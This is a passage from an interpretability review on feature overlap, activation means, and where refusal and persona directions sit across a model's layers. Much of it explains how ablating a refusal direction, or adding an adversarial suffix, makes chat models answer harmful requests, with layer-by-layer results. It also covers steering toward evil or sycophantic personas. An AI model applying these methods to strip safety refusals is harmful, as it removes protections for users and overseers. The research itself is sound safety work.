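Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, measured the overlaps in real models, starting with the embedding table. They built 28 semantic axes, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. For each axis, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other, scaled the differences to the same length and averaged them. They compared the positions of 301 words on these axes with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The main tests used Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

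The positions matched the human ratings reasonably well, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 depending on the axis. The axes also overlapped. In the 12-billion-parameter model, many pairs had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, roughly 6 to 19 times the typical value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. These overlaps reflected the scales' meanings. The more closely people's ratings on two scales were correlated, the higher the cosine between the two axes tended to be (correlation 0.76).

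To test whether the overlaps affect behaviour, Kozlowski and colleagues moved one word at a time along one axis and measured the change on the others. They added a vector 0.35 times as long as the word's embedding, then scaled the result back to the original length. They asked the model which of two antonyms it associated more with the word, and compared the probabilities of the two answers before and after the move. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind".

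Side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two axes, as expected from the geometry of adding a vector. If c is the cosine, shifting a word's vector by 0.35 of its length along one axis also moves it by 0.35c of its length along the other, or about a tenth when c is 0.3. In the smallest model, side effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. They were weaker but still clear in the larger Gemma models, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

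Whitening, which evens out the variance in all directions, is one way to transform the space so that the axes no longer overlap. Kozlowski and colleagues found that it reduced the match with human ratings by about 20%, which suggests that some of the overlap is part of how the model represents the words' meanings. They connect this with Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's 1986 argument that overlapping representations let a network apply what it learns about one thing to similar things. If so, a model that kept related features fully apart could lose some of this ability.

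Embeddings are the input to the first layer, and later layers could in principle separate the axes. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, therefore repeated the test on activations from later layers, using 360 words and 32 axes. They put each word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations. They used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B, which is 30% of the way through the model and near the end of its early layers, and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, which is halfway through.

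The 32 axes still overlapped. Their first three principal components (directions chosen to capture as much of the axes' variance as possible) accounted for over 45% of the variance in the small model and over 33% in the large one. If the axes had been at right angles, three components would have accounted for about 9%, or 3.1% each. In both models, the first component corresponded closely to good versus bad.

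To test steering, Kozlowski and Boutyline added a vector a third as long as the activation, at one layer and only at the tokens of the word being rated. The edit could therefore change the answer only by changing how the model represented that word. Side effects again rose with the cosine between the axes. They were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the intended effects were also only about a tenth as large. The large model was harder to steer overall, so its smaller side effects do not show that its features are more separate.

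The overlap may not cause all of these side effects. People tend to rate soft things as kind, and a model that has learned this association could infer in its later layers that a softer word is also kinder, even if the two directions were at right angles. Since the cosines follow human associations closely, both explanations predict similar results. Ablating only the shared part of two axes would help distinguish between the explanations.

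These studies give good evidence that features with related meanings overlap far more than random ones. At cosines of 0.1 to 0.3, ablating one axis would remove 1% to 9% of another's own signal, and more when both are active. A direction along the good–bad component would overlap with many axes, so removing it could weaken many distinctions at once. A refusal direction might have this component because it comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, but neither study included refusal. Separate tests are needed to show whether cosine also predicts the side effects of editing refusal or a persona.

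The axes also concern aspects of word meaning, such as kindness or speed. Neither study measured grammar or the joining of word fragments, so widespread overlap among meanings doesn't imply that any of those meanings overlap with basic language processing.

### The mean that all texts share

The mean term, (u·μ)², can be large even if u is unrelated to any particular feature. Activations are offset from zero in a consistent direction, so their average, μ, is not close to zero.

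Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, showed that the offset, the part of the activations common to all text, can hide differences between genres. They averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL at layer 29 over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and looked for the vocabulary words closest to each average. The top five words were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the average over general text, the closest words included "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy, and "victorious" and "triumph" for sports.

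The toy-model picture suggests one source of this common part. If an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength x_i, then the mean is:

μ = Σᵢ E[x_i] W_i

Here Σ is a sum over features, not the covariance matrix. A feature is usually either absent or present to some degree, so its strength is rarely negative and doesn't average out to zero. Features that occur in most texts contribute the most. This fits an older finding, which *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) attributes to Mu and Viswanath (2018), that word embeddings share a dominant mean direction, and that this direction and the next few largest encode word frequency more than meaning.

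Training then strengthens the mean. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, tracked it while training Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, on 100 billion tokens. The ratio of the mean's length to the typical (root-mean-square) length of an activation generally rose during training, most of all in the early and middle layers. The increase came from both attention and MLP blocks early in training, and mainly from MLP blocks later. In the deepest layer of the trained model, almost every token's activation had a positive cosine with the mean, and the mean had a cosine of about 0.99 with the direction that accounted for most of the activations' squared length.

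Suppose the mean accounts for half of the average squared length of the activations, and u has a cosine of 0.3 with it. Removing u then takes away 0.09 × 0.5 = 4.5% of the squared length through the mean alone. Removing a random direction would take away about 0.02% on average, so the overlap with the mean makes the change nearly 200 times larger.

The change also affects every text. Simon and colleagues split the input to any unit that reads the activation x with weights w into two parts:

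w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

Each reading has a constant part, which is the same for every input, and a part that depends on the text. In an example from a study of why some units in sparse autoencoders never respond, one coordinate is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A weight of only 0.01 on that coordinate adds about 10 to every reading, which swamps the variation in the others. The same arithmetic applies to a neuron in the model. Ablating a direction u changes the constant part of the neuron's input by −(u·μ)(w·u), where μ is the mean activation and w is the neuron's input weights. This has the same effect as moving the neuron's threshold on every text. If u overlaps only with a rare feature, ablating it leaves the neuron's input unchanged on most texts, because they don't contain the feature.

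Removing part of the mean can also affect features at right angles to it, because language models rescale each activation according to its total length before a block processes it. If the mean made up 80% of the squared length and an edit removed all of it, rescaling would make everything else about 2.2 times larger. Simon and colleagues cite recent work which found that large constant components act as rescaling factors and help keep training stable, so a model may depend on them even though they carry no information about the text.

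Difference-in-means subtracts one average from another, which cancels whatever they share. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that methods based on contrasts may work partly for this reason. But the resulting direction can still overlap with the mean. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the average answered prompt, (1, 1, 2), has a component of 1.4 along the refusal direction. Ablation turns it into (0.16, −0.12, 2), which is unlike the activations that the later layers normally receive from harmless prompts.

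How much this matters in practice probably differs from model to model, and the same cosine with the mean could be harmless in one but damaging in another. Jorgensen and colleagues found a substantial offset in GPT-J 6B and GPT-NeoX 20B but a much smaller one in Llama 2. Simon and colleagues compared the length of the mean with the overall spread of the activations around it. The ratio was about 15 in AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but below 1 in GPT-2, where the mean made up less than half of the average squared length. Among six recent language models in *Kronecker Embeddings*, GPT-OSS-120B had the most lopsided embeddings, about 60 times more so than the next model's.

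The offset also extends beyond the early layers. In GPT-2 Large and XL, it was small at first, grew over the first few layers and rose again in the last few. An edit could therefore do damage by changing the mean at almost any depth, though perhaps least at the very start.

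## Where refusal sits across the layers

To measure how far refusal overlaps with ordinary language processing, one can start by finding the layers where refusal can be read from the activations and the layers where it affects the output. Most research on this builds on work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a refusal direction in all 13 open chat models they tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction at every layer made the models answer harmful requests they normally refuse, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones.

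### One direction from many candidates

A chat model receives each request inside a template, a fixed text that ends with a marker opening the model's turn. For each layer and each template token after the request, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference-in-means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Llama 3 8B has five such tokens and 32 layers, which gives 160 candidate directions. They tried each candidate on 32 more instructions of each kind and chose the one whose ablation reduced refusal the most, provided that it met three conditions:

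- Adding the direction makes the model likely to refuse harmless instructions.
- Ablating it shifts the model's output on harmless instructions by a KL divergence below 0.1.
- It comes from the first 80% of the layers.

The KL limit still allows noticeable changes. For example, if the original model gives two possible first words probabilities of 90% and 10%, an edit could move them to about 72% and 28% before reaching the limit. The limit on depth excludes directions that merely represent a word. These models tend to begin refusals with a few set phrases, such as "I cannot", so a direction near the output might only make the word "I" more likely. Ablating it would block that word without changing what led the model to refuse.

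The table gives the depth of each model's chosen layer as a percentage of all layers, and the percentage-point change in benchmark scores for the largest model in each family.

| Family | Depth of chosen layer, smallest to largest model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 63%, 53%, 58%, 78% | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Yi | 63%, 62% | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemma | 56%, 50% | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
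| Llama 2 | 44%, 65%, 26% | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 | 38%, 31% | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |

Nine of the 13 directions come from the halfway point or deeper. Only two, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, come from the first third of the layers, and these may still come after the model has joined word fragments into words. The direction in Llama 2 70B comes 26% of the way through the model, after 21 layers, whereas Llama 2 7B needs only about six layers to join the pieces of a six-fragment word.

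Apart from TruthfulQA, most benchmark changes across the 13 models were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU. Yi 34B's scores on MMLU and WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, also fell by more than chance would explain.

All 13 models lost accuracy on TruthfulQA, by up to 5.9 points. The questions in this benchmark cover misconceptions, stereotypes and conspiracy theories. Arditi and colleagues suggest that such questions are close to the ones models refuse. In one example, a user asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, and the unedited Llama 3 8B rejects the premise. An edit that makes the model more likely to go along with a request could lower this score even if the model's knowledge is intact.

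### The selection effect

The KL condition removes the candidate directions whose ablation most disturbs harmless text, so the benchmark scores describe directions that Arditi and colleagues chose partly for being separable. The scores are good evidence that each model has at least one refusal direction that can be removed with little damage to other abilities, but not that refusal directions in general are separate from those abilities. Some of the chosen directions only just qualified, with a KL divergence of 0.092 for Llama 2 13B and 0.091 for Gemma 7B, compared with 0.014 for Qwen 14B.

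The filter can exclude nearly every candidate. When Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) applied it to Qwen2.5 7B in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, only one candidate both induced refusal and stayed under the KL limit. Most difference-in-means directions had excessive side effects in many of their models, especially in the Qwen2.5 family. A typical candidate in these models is much less separable than the one the method reports.

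A better-chosen direction can also reduce the damage. Wollschläger and colleagues trained refusal directions by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts. Ablating these directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means directions, but the loss on TruthfulQA was about 40% smaller on average. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction and to 56.7 with the trained one. So at least part of the loss came from the choice of direction, not from removing refusal. It is less clear what else the difference-in-means direction contained, but it may have included features for other properties of the prompt, such as its language.

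The selection rule also limits what the chosen depths can show. An early candidate might be rejected because it has little effect on refusal or because ablating it damages harmless text, and the chosen depths don't show which. The ablation also covered every layer, so it removed the Llama 2 7B direction from layers 1 and 2 even though that direction came from layer 14. It may represent something else in those early layers.

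### Why the early difference is small

Part of the scarcity of early directions follows from the choice of token. The template tokens are the same in every prompt, so the last one starts with the same embedding, e, whether the request is harmful or not. Writing a_k and m_k for what the attention and MLP blocks of layer k add to this token, its activation at the start of layer l is:

h_l = e + Σ (a_k + m_k), summed over all layers k before l

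Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one cancels e. The difference-in-means is then:

r_l = Σ (Δa_k + Δm_k)

where Δ marks the difference between the two averages. Before the first layer there is nothing to sum, so the difference is exactly zero. It can grow only as attention copies information from the request to the template token.

This holds for models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which do not add position to the embedding. GPT-2 does add it, so if harmful prompts were longer on average than harmless ones, the difference in such a model would start at a nonzero value that reflects prompt length.

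Arditi and colleagues observed attention heads supplying the refusal signal in Qwen 1.8B. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at the last token normally attended to the user's request. When the researchers appended an adversarial suffix, a string of text that stops the model from refusing, these heads attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. The experiment tested only one suffix on one model, but the result fits the account of how the signal reaches the template token.

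A small difference can be a problem because researchers scale the direction to length one before ablating it. Ablation then removes the activation's entire component along that direction, however small the original difference was. If that difference was mostly chance variation between the two sets of prompts, the edit removes an arbitrary direction.

How likely this is depends on the number of prompts and on how much activations vary within each set. Suppose a typical activation lies a distance s from the average of its set. With 128 prompts in each set, chance alone will make the two averages differ by about s × √(2/128), or s/8. The measured direction will then have a cosine of about 0.99 with the true one if the true difference has length s, but only about 0.37 if it has length s/20.

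However, s is small for the same reason the difference is. Before the first layer, the template token has the same activation in every prompt, so the difference and the variation are both zero. They then grow together, and the algebra doesn't show which grows faster.

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) provide some evidence that early directions can be reliable. They computed a harm direction for each layer using linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference between two averages for the variation within each set. They repeated this on five random splits of their data, each using 80% for training. At layer 4, the directions from different splits had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.98 in four models. Any two training sets share about 80% of their prompts, which explains some of this agreement. But if the difference between the averages were pure noise,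 that overlap would produce a cosine of only about 0.8. With enough data, the direction at layer 4 is reproducible, though it may still represent vocabulary or phrasing instead of harm.

Mohammad and Bayazıt also measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and each layer's harm direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity for harmful prompts stayed near zero until about layer 8 of 32, then rose steadily to 0.4 or more in the last layers. For harmless prompts, it stayed near zero on average.

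The cosine began to rise at different depths for different kinds of harm. On average, it passed a set threshold at layer 9 for violence, layer 11 for hate speech, layer 14 for direct harmful requests and layer 19 for social stereotypes. Hate speech took about a third of the layers to register at the last token, even though it might seem detectable from single words such as slurs. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, passed the threshold earliest, at about layer 7. This is surprising because they are meant to conceal harm, but their distinctive format may explain it.

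### Ablating one layer at a time

Researchers can test where a model uses a direction by ablating it at a single layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt did this with their harm direction in two text models, and Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, did it in models that accept speech. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, removed groups of related features at three depths of Gemma 2 9B. All three studies found that early edits had little effect on refusal of harmful requests.

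| Model and measure | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: refusal rate (94.5% unedited) | 89.0% (layer 4) | 61.0% (peak layer) | 88.0% (layer 30) |
| OLMo 2 7B: refusal rate (93.0% unedited) | 90.5% (layer 4) | 58.5% (peak layer) | 86.5% (layer 30) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B: change in refusal margin | −0.10 (layer 8) | −9.19 (layer 17) | −5.43 (layer 20) |
| Gemma 2 9B: change in compliance, on a scale of 0 to 5 | +0.05 (layer 9) | +0.85 (layer 20) | +0.75 (layer 31) |

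For the first two rows, Mohammad and Bayazıt used 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refuse. After the edit, the model wrote 50 tokens, and another model judged whether the text was a refusal. The peak layer is the one where alignment with the harm direction rises fastest, usually between layers 14 and 18. At that layer, the edit stopped about a third of refusals. At layer 4 in Llama, it stopped 11 out of 200, close to what chance could produce.

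The contrast is large, but the test is fairly rough because it covers only three depths and has no control with random directions. The labels in the results also suggest that Mohammad and Bayazıt used the peak layer's direction for all three edits. If so, the weak effect at layer 4 may only mean that the model does not yet represent harm along that direction at that layer, and an edit using layer 4's own direction could have had a stronger effect.

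Foo and Lee avoided this problem by computing a separate difference-in-means direction for each layer. Their models attach a speech front end to a text language model, and the harmful requests were standard text prompts read aloud. They measured the refusal margin, G = log(P_refuse / P_comply), which compares the probabilities of two sets of first words. One set contains words that tend to open refusals, such as "I'm" or "Sorry", and the other contains words such as "Sure" or "Here". They computed each direction on some categories of harm and tested it on others.

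Before any edit, Qwen2.5-Omni had an average margin of 6.85, so refusal words were about 900 times as likely as compliance words. Ablation at layer 16 lowered the margin by 7.10, which made compliance words slightly more likely. Ablation at layer 8, 29% of the way through the model, lowered the margin by only 0.10, which reduced the odds of refusal by about 10%. Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any layer. The effect of ablation peaked at layer 17 and was still about half as large at layer 26 of 28.

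But harmful and harmless prompts could already be told apart at layer 8. Ranking prompts by the position of their activations along that layer's direction placed a harmful prompt above a harmless one at least 99.7% of the time.

The wording of the harmless prompts explains some of these results. The harmful prompts were natural requests, but Foo and Lee generated the harmless ones from templates, so the directions may partly separate natural from templated writing. With naturally written harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, but it was still much stronger than the effect at layer 8, which was −0.03.

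The weak effect at layer 8 could also mean that later layers restore what a single edit removes. Foo and Lee therefore ablated the directions of layers 8 to 15 together, which lowered the margin by 6.01. But layer 15 is in the band where single edits have the strongest effects, so it may account for most of this drop. A test on layers 1 to 10 alone would be more informative about the early layers.

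The result probably applies to text models too. A direction computed from the same prompts given to the language model as text had 99% of the effect of the one computed from speech. The strongest effects in four other audio models also came from layers 60% to 71% of the way through, although Foo and Lee did not test every layer.

A large change in the margin does not always change the answer. Ablation lowered the margin by six to eight units in Qwen2.5-Omni, Ultravox and DeSTA, but it turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA's. Ultravox and DeSTA started with higher margins, 13.12 and 8.18, so both probably still favoured refusal words after the edit, by roughly 200 to 1 and 9 to 1 respectively. Whether a model refuses evidently depends on more than its first word, because Ultravox had the larger remaining margin and still gave more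 harmful answers than DeSTA.

Late layers also influence how a model words its refusals. Khindkar and Povarova used a sparse autoencoder to find 250 features associated with harmful requests and removed them from Gemma 2 9B at layer 9, 20 or 31 of 42. Removal at layer 9 barely changed compliance with harmful requests, while removal at layers 20 and 31 increased it by similar amounts. After removal at layer 31, the remaining refusals tended to be impersonal warnings, such as "This is a dangerous request", instead of statements like "I cannot provide instructions".

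The edit at layer 31 also had the side effect of making the model more compliant with requests about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", while the same edit at layer 20 hardly affected compliance with these requests. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that by layer 31 the features have more to do with producing the language of refusal than with recognising a type of request. The experiment used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, and the confidence interval for the side effect ran from 0.05 to 1.35, so its size is very uncertain.

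Features for requests about the model itself followed a different pattern. Removing them raised compliance by 0.35 at layer 9 and by 0.20 at the two later layers. With so few prompts, these differences could be noise, but they are a reason not to assume that every kind of refusal becomes important at the same depth.

### One direction or many

Khindkar and Povarova's two kinds of refusal also have different directions at layer 20, with a cosine of 0.25 between them. Removing the features for harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100%. Removing the features for questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal of harmful requests. Their experiments do not rule out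 other directions that could do the same, although the title of their paper attributes refusal to a single direction, which these results seem to contradict.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for such alternatives and found whole regions of them, called cones. They trained sets of perpendicular directions so that any combination of a set's directions, with no negative weights, also controlled refusal. In two dimensions, a cone contains all the directions between two perpendicular arrows. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Within the Qwen2.5 family, control got worse as they added dimensions to the cone. It worsened faster in the smaller models, perhaps because their residual streams have fewer dimensions.

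Editing one direction can affect another even when the cosine between them is zero. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means one and found that ablating either weakened the other in later layers. Subtracting one direction cannot directly change an orthogonal component, so the effect must come from the blocks in between, which read the first direction and write to the second.

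They then applied a stricter test, counting two directions as representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at each layer tested. Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still controlled refusal far better than random ones, although each additional direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these directions together suppressed refusal more than ablating any one of them, and ablating four together suppressed it more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers brought no such gain. This suggests that those directions are versions of one signal, while the independent directions capture different parts of the mechanism.

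This evidence is limited because training can find a direction that works even if the model doesn't normally use it. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for text that would suppress one independent direction and found some, so ordinary input can affect that direction. They also trained every direction on the same target responses, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction, so the set may miss mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

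In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied more kinds of refusal by computing difference-in-means directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly orthogonal. Directions for safety-related refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete questions or tasks beyond the model's abilities.

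Steering along almost any of these directions had the same overall effect. In Gemma, each made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Rates this high leave little room for the directions to differ, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The directions differed mainly in style. The one for questions about the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

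The directions differed more clearly under ablation. Joad and colleagues ablated directions computed from single categories of prompts and measured the share of harmful prompts each model stopped refusing. In Gemma, the share was at most 14% and usually under 5%, compared with 81% for a mixed direction computed from prompts in all 11 categories. In Llama 3 8B, it was 14% to 39% for single-category directions and 70% for the mixed direction. Qwen 7B was less consistent. The share was under 15% for most single-category directions but 74% for one, close to the 87% for the mixed direction.

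Both results could hold under a simple model in which each category's direction is the sum of a shared core and a category-specific part, all equal in length and at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the range for Gemma. Steering along any of them adds a substantial amount of the core, so they all cause refusal. Ablating any one of them leaves half of the core's signal, because its squared cosine with the core is 0.5. Averaging all 11 directions preserves the core but mostly averages out the category-specific parts. This raises the squared cosine to 11/12, so ablating the average leaves only 8% of the core's signal.

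Joad and colleagues' analysis with sparse autoencoders supports this picture. They found a small group of features active in refusals across the categories, and a larger number specific to one or a few. They write that ablating the direction for safety refusals removed most refusals of that kind, but this is inconsistent with their pooled results, in which it stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. Arditi and colleagues found a much larger effect from a similar direction, although they used 128 prompts per set instead of 32 and chose the layer and token for each model differently.

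If a single direction captures most of the core, adding more should bring little improvement. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, from October 2026, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with one, two, three and five directions. It defines the dimensionality of a behaviour as the number of directions beyond which control stops improving. For refusals of harmful requests, that number was one. Different methods of computing the direction produced different directions that worked about equally well, consistent with the finding that many directions are usable. The number may also depend on training, since some training methods are designed to spread refusal over more directions.

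The study found a different pattern when models were instructed to decline every request. Even five directions did not reliably control these refusals. Ablating the directions hardly reduced the refusals in Llama. In Qwen, ablation changed refusal but also made the replies less coherent, perhaps because the directions overlapped with more general abilities. The directions for refusing harmful requests also did little to suppress instructed refusals.

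Arditi and colleagues' results are weak evidence of the same distinction. With the direction ablated, Llama 2 7B complied with 80% of harmful test requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). It complied with only 23% when it had its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content. The instruction seems to have restored much of the refusal without the ablated direction. Qwen 7B, by contrast, complied with about 75% to 80% of requests even with Llama's system prompt.

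The method may partly explain the contrast between the two kinds of refusal. The October 2026 study computed the directions for harmful requests from activations at the end of prompts, but it computed the directions for instructed refusal from activations at the end of completed replies. By then the model has already refused, so the activations may represent the wording of the reply more than the decision to give it. The study also ablated only the middle third of the layers by default. The directions for harmful requests have much of their effect there, but instructed refusal may depend on layers outside that range.

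## Where persona and style sit across the layers

A persona is a character that a model keeps up throughout a reply, such as a flatterer, a robot or its default helpful Assistant. Style is how the reply is worded, for example formally or casually. Researchers can measure refusal at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, but they usually measure persona and style on the words of the reply. An early-layer direction for persona or style can therefore mean something different from one for refusal.

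### Building a persona vector

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced the usual method for computing persona vectors, which Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe and reuse in *Steering at the Source*. For each trait, the researchers prepare five pairs of system prompts. For malice, one prompt in a pair tells the model to show cruelty in its answers, and the other tells it to be kind and helpful. The model answers the same 20 questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 replies. The researchers then average the residual stream at each layer l over all the tokens of each reply. The persona vector v_l is the difference between the mean of these averages for replies with the trait and the mean for replies without it.

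*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applied the method to 53 traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a version of it for 240. Some researchers filter the replies first. *Persona Matters* (2026) kept only replies that a judge model scored at least 50 out of 100 on both the trait and coherence.

The subtraction cancels what the paired replies have in common, including most of the subject matter, since the questions are the same. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) describes the remainder as the persona direction, but the remainder also includes anything else that differs consistently between the two sets. For example, if enthusiastic replies also have shorter sentences, more exclamation marks and a warmer tone than neutral ones, the vector mixes all of these with enthusiasm.

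The mixing is total at the model's input. Before the first layer, each token's activation is just its embedding (in models with rotary position encoding), so the persona vector is:

v_0 = Σ_w (p₊(w) − p₋(w)) e_w

Here e_w is the embedding of token w, and p₊(w) and p₋(w) are its average frequencies in replies with and without the trait. Suppose exclamation marks make up 4% of the tokens in enthusiastic replies and 1% in neutral ones. The vector then contains 0.03 times the embedding of "!". At this point it records differences in word frequency and nothing else. The refusal direction, by contrast, starts at zero, because researchers measure it at a fixed template token. In deeper layers, the blocks add their own differences, as they do for refusal:

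v_l = v_0 + Σ (Δa_k + Δm_k), summed over all layers k before l

The difference in vocabulary therefore stays in the vector unless a later block cancels it.

Some observations fit this account. Izawa and colleagues noticed that incoherent replies often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially when the persona was enthusiastic, humorous or sycophantic. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 style traits in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. Many worked on the short questions used to build them but worked much less well when the model wrote emails or summaries, which suggests that the vectors had also captured features of the original task. Neither study measured how much of a vector reflects vocabulary or sentence length, which would require replies matched for both.

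### The persona direction turns at one attention layer

Izawa and colleagues made vectors for six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser") at every layer of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and computed the cosine between the vectors from different layers. The direction changed gradually in the early layers, then turned sharply at the attention block of layer 20 in Qwen (about 71% of the way through the model) and layer 14 in Llama (about 44%). After that it stayed nearly constant through the last layer.

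In the sum above, the attention block at that layer adds a difference that is large compared with the total so far and points in another direction. If the accumulated difference has length 1 and the block adds a perpendicular one of length 2, the new direction has a cosine of only 0.45 with the old one. As a check, Izawa and colleagues tracked the average activation over replies to 1,000 ordinary questions. It changed sharply at other layers, so the turn is not a general feature of how these models process text.

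They then added persona vectors to the output of one block at a time. Editing the attention block at the turning point made traits much stronger, while editing MLP blocks had little effect. The location is slightly imprecise, since the hallucinating persona in Qwen responded best at layer 19, and in a later experiment they treat layers 15 and 19 as places where steering also strengthened traits.

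Within the attention block, three heads in each model, which Izawa and colleagues call style modulation heads, contributed most to the persona vector for nearly every trait. When a system prompt asked for a persona, zeroing the output of these heads and of similar heads in layers 15 and 19 of Qwen sharply reduced the trait, while zeroing random heads did not. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable, and scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, did not fall when the edit covered only layer 20. This is good evidence that a persona can be removed at this depth without damaging ordinary language. Steering the heads under a neutral prompt also produced the traits, so they can do more than relay the system prompt's instruction to the reply.

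### What head-level edits did to coherence

Adding a persona vector to the residual stream can make the text incoherent. In one example, Qwen had already been told to be humorous when a user asked how to recycle household items. A judge model scored the coherence of the text out of 100, and the score fell from 78 without steering to 46, 11 and 2 as the steering strength rose to 1, 1.5 and 2. The reply ended in strings of "like, like". Across all personas except the hallucinating one, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where coherence had fallen sharply.

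Steering only the three heads did much less harm. To compare edits, Izawa and colleagues calculated the average trait score each could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, this score was 60.7 for the three heads, 29.6 for the residual stream just after the attention block and 17.8 for the residual stream after the MLP block. They tested both strengthening and suppressing each of six personas, and steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of the 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

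The three exceptions in Llama all involved strengthening a harmful persona. For hallucination, the residual stream after attention scored 56.3 and the heads scored 38.5. Part of the difficulty with this persona comes from the scoring, because the judge is told to give full marks only to answers that contain no hallucinations. The judge agreed with human raters on 92% of coherence comparisons, but each comparison paired a reply scored above 80 with one scored between 10 and 30, so this is weak evidence of how well they agree on smaller differences.

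Izawa and colleagues attribute the damage to unrelated information in the residual stream. The persona vector there sums the contributions of all earlier blocks, including the difference in vocabulary from the input, while a head's vector contains only what that head adds. This would explain why narrower edits do less harm. The result also shows that coherence can depend heavily on which component an edit targets, since the sites they compared are all at about the same depth.

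The single turn may also be specific to these two models. Gemma 3 12B had several sharp turns, and steering worked at many attention layers between 18 and 28 out of 48. Qwen3 30B had no clear turn, and steering worked best at layers 27, 32 and 39 out of 48. All of these layers are beyond the first third of the model.

### The Assistant and its personas at three depths

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study how Gemma 3 4B represents who is speaking. They compared the default Assistant, four roleplay personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and characters in stories the model wrote. They recorded features at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I", in layers 9, 17 and 22 of 34 (26%, 50% and 65% of the way through).

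To find out what each feature does, they steered the model along it in both directions, generated 72 outputs and had a judge model describe the change. They kept features that distinguished between the settings and had a consistent effect. The table gives the number of features in the main groups.

| Effect of steering along the feature | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the text more literary | 27 | 35 | 30 |
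| Changes the tone, such as formal or childlike | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Introduces a subject, such as animals or teaching | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Brings out the Assistant | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| All features kept, including other groups | 108 | 225 | 196 |

The two later layers had about twice as many features, with a peak at layer 17, and the features' effects became narrower. At layer 9, steering could make a roleplay character describe itself as an AI, or replace the character with an Assistant explaining how it would play the part. At layer 17, most of the Assistant features affected single habits, such as offering help or reassuring the user. Two Assistant features were left at layer 22, one of which represented Gemma specifically as a language model from Google.

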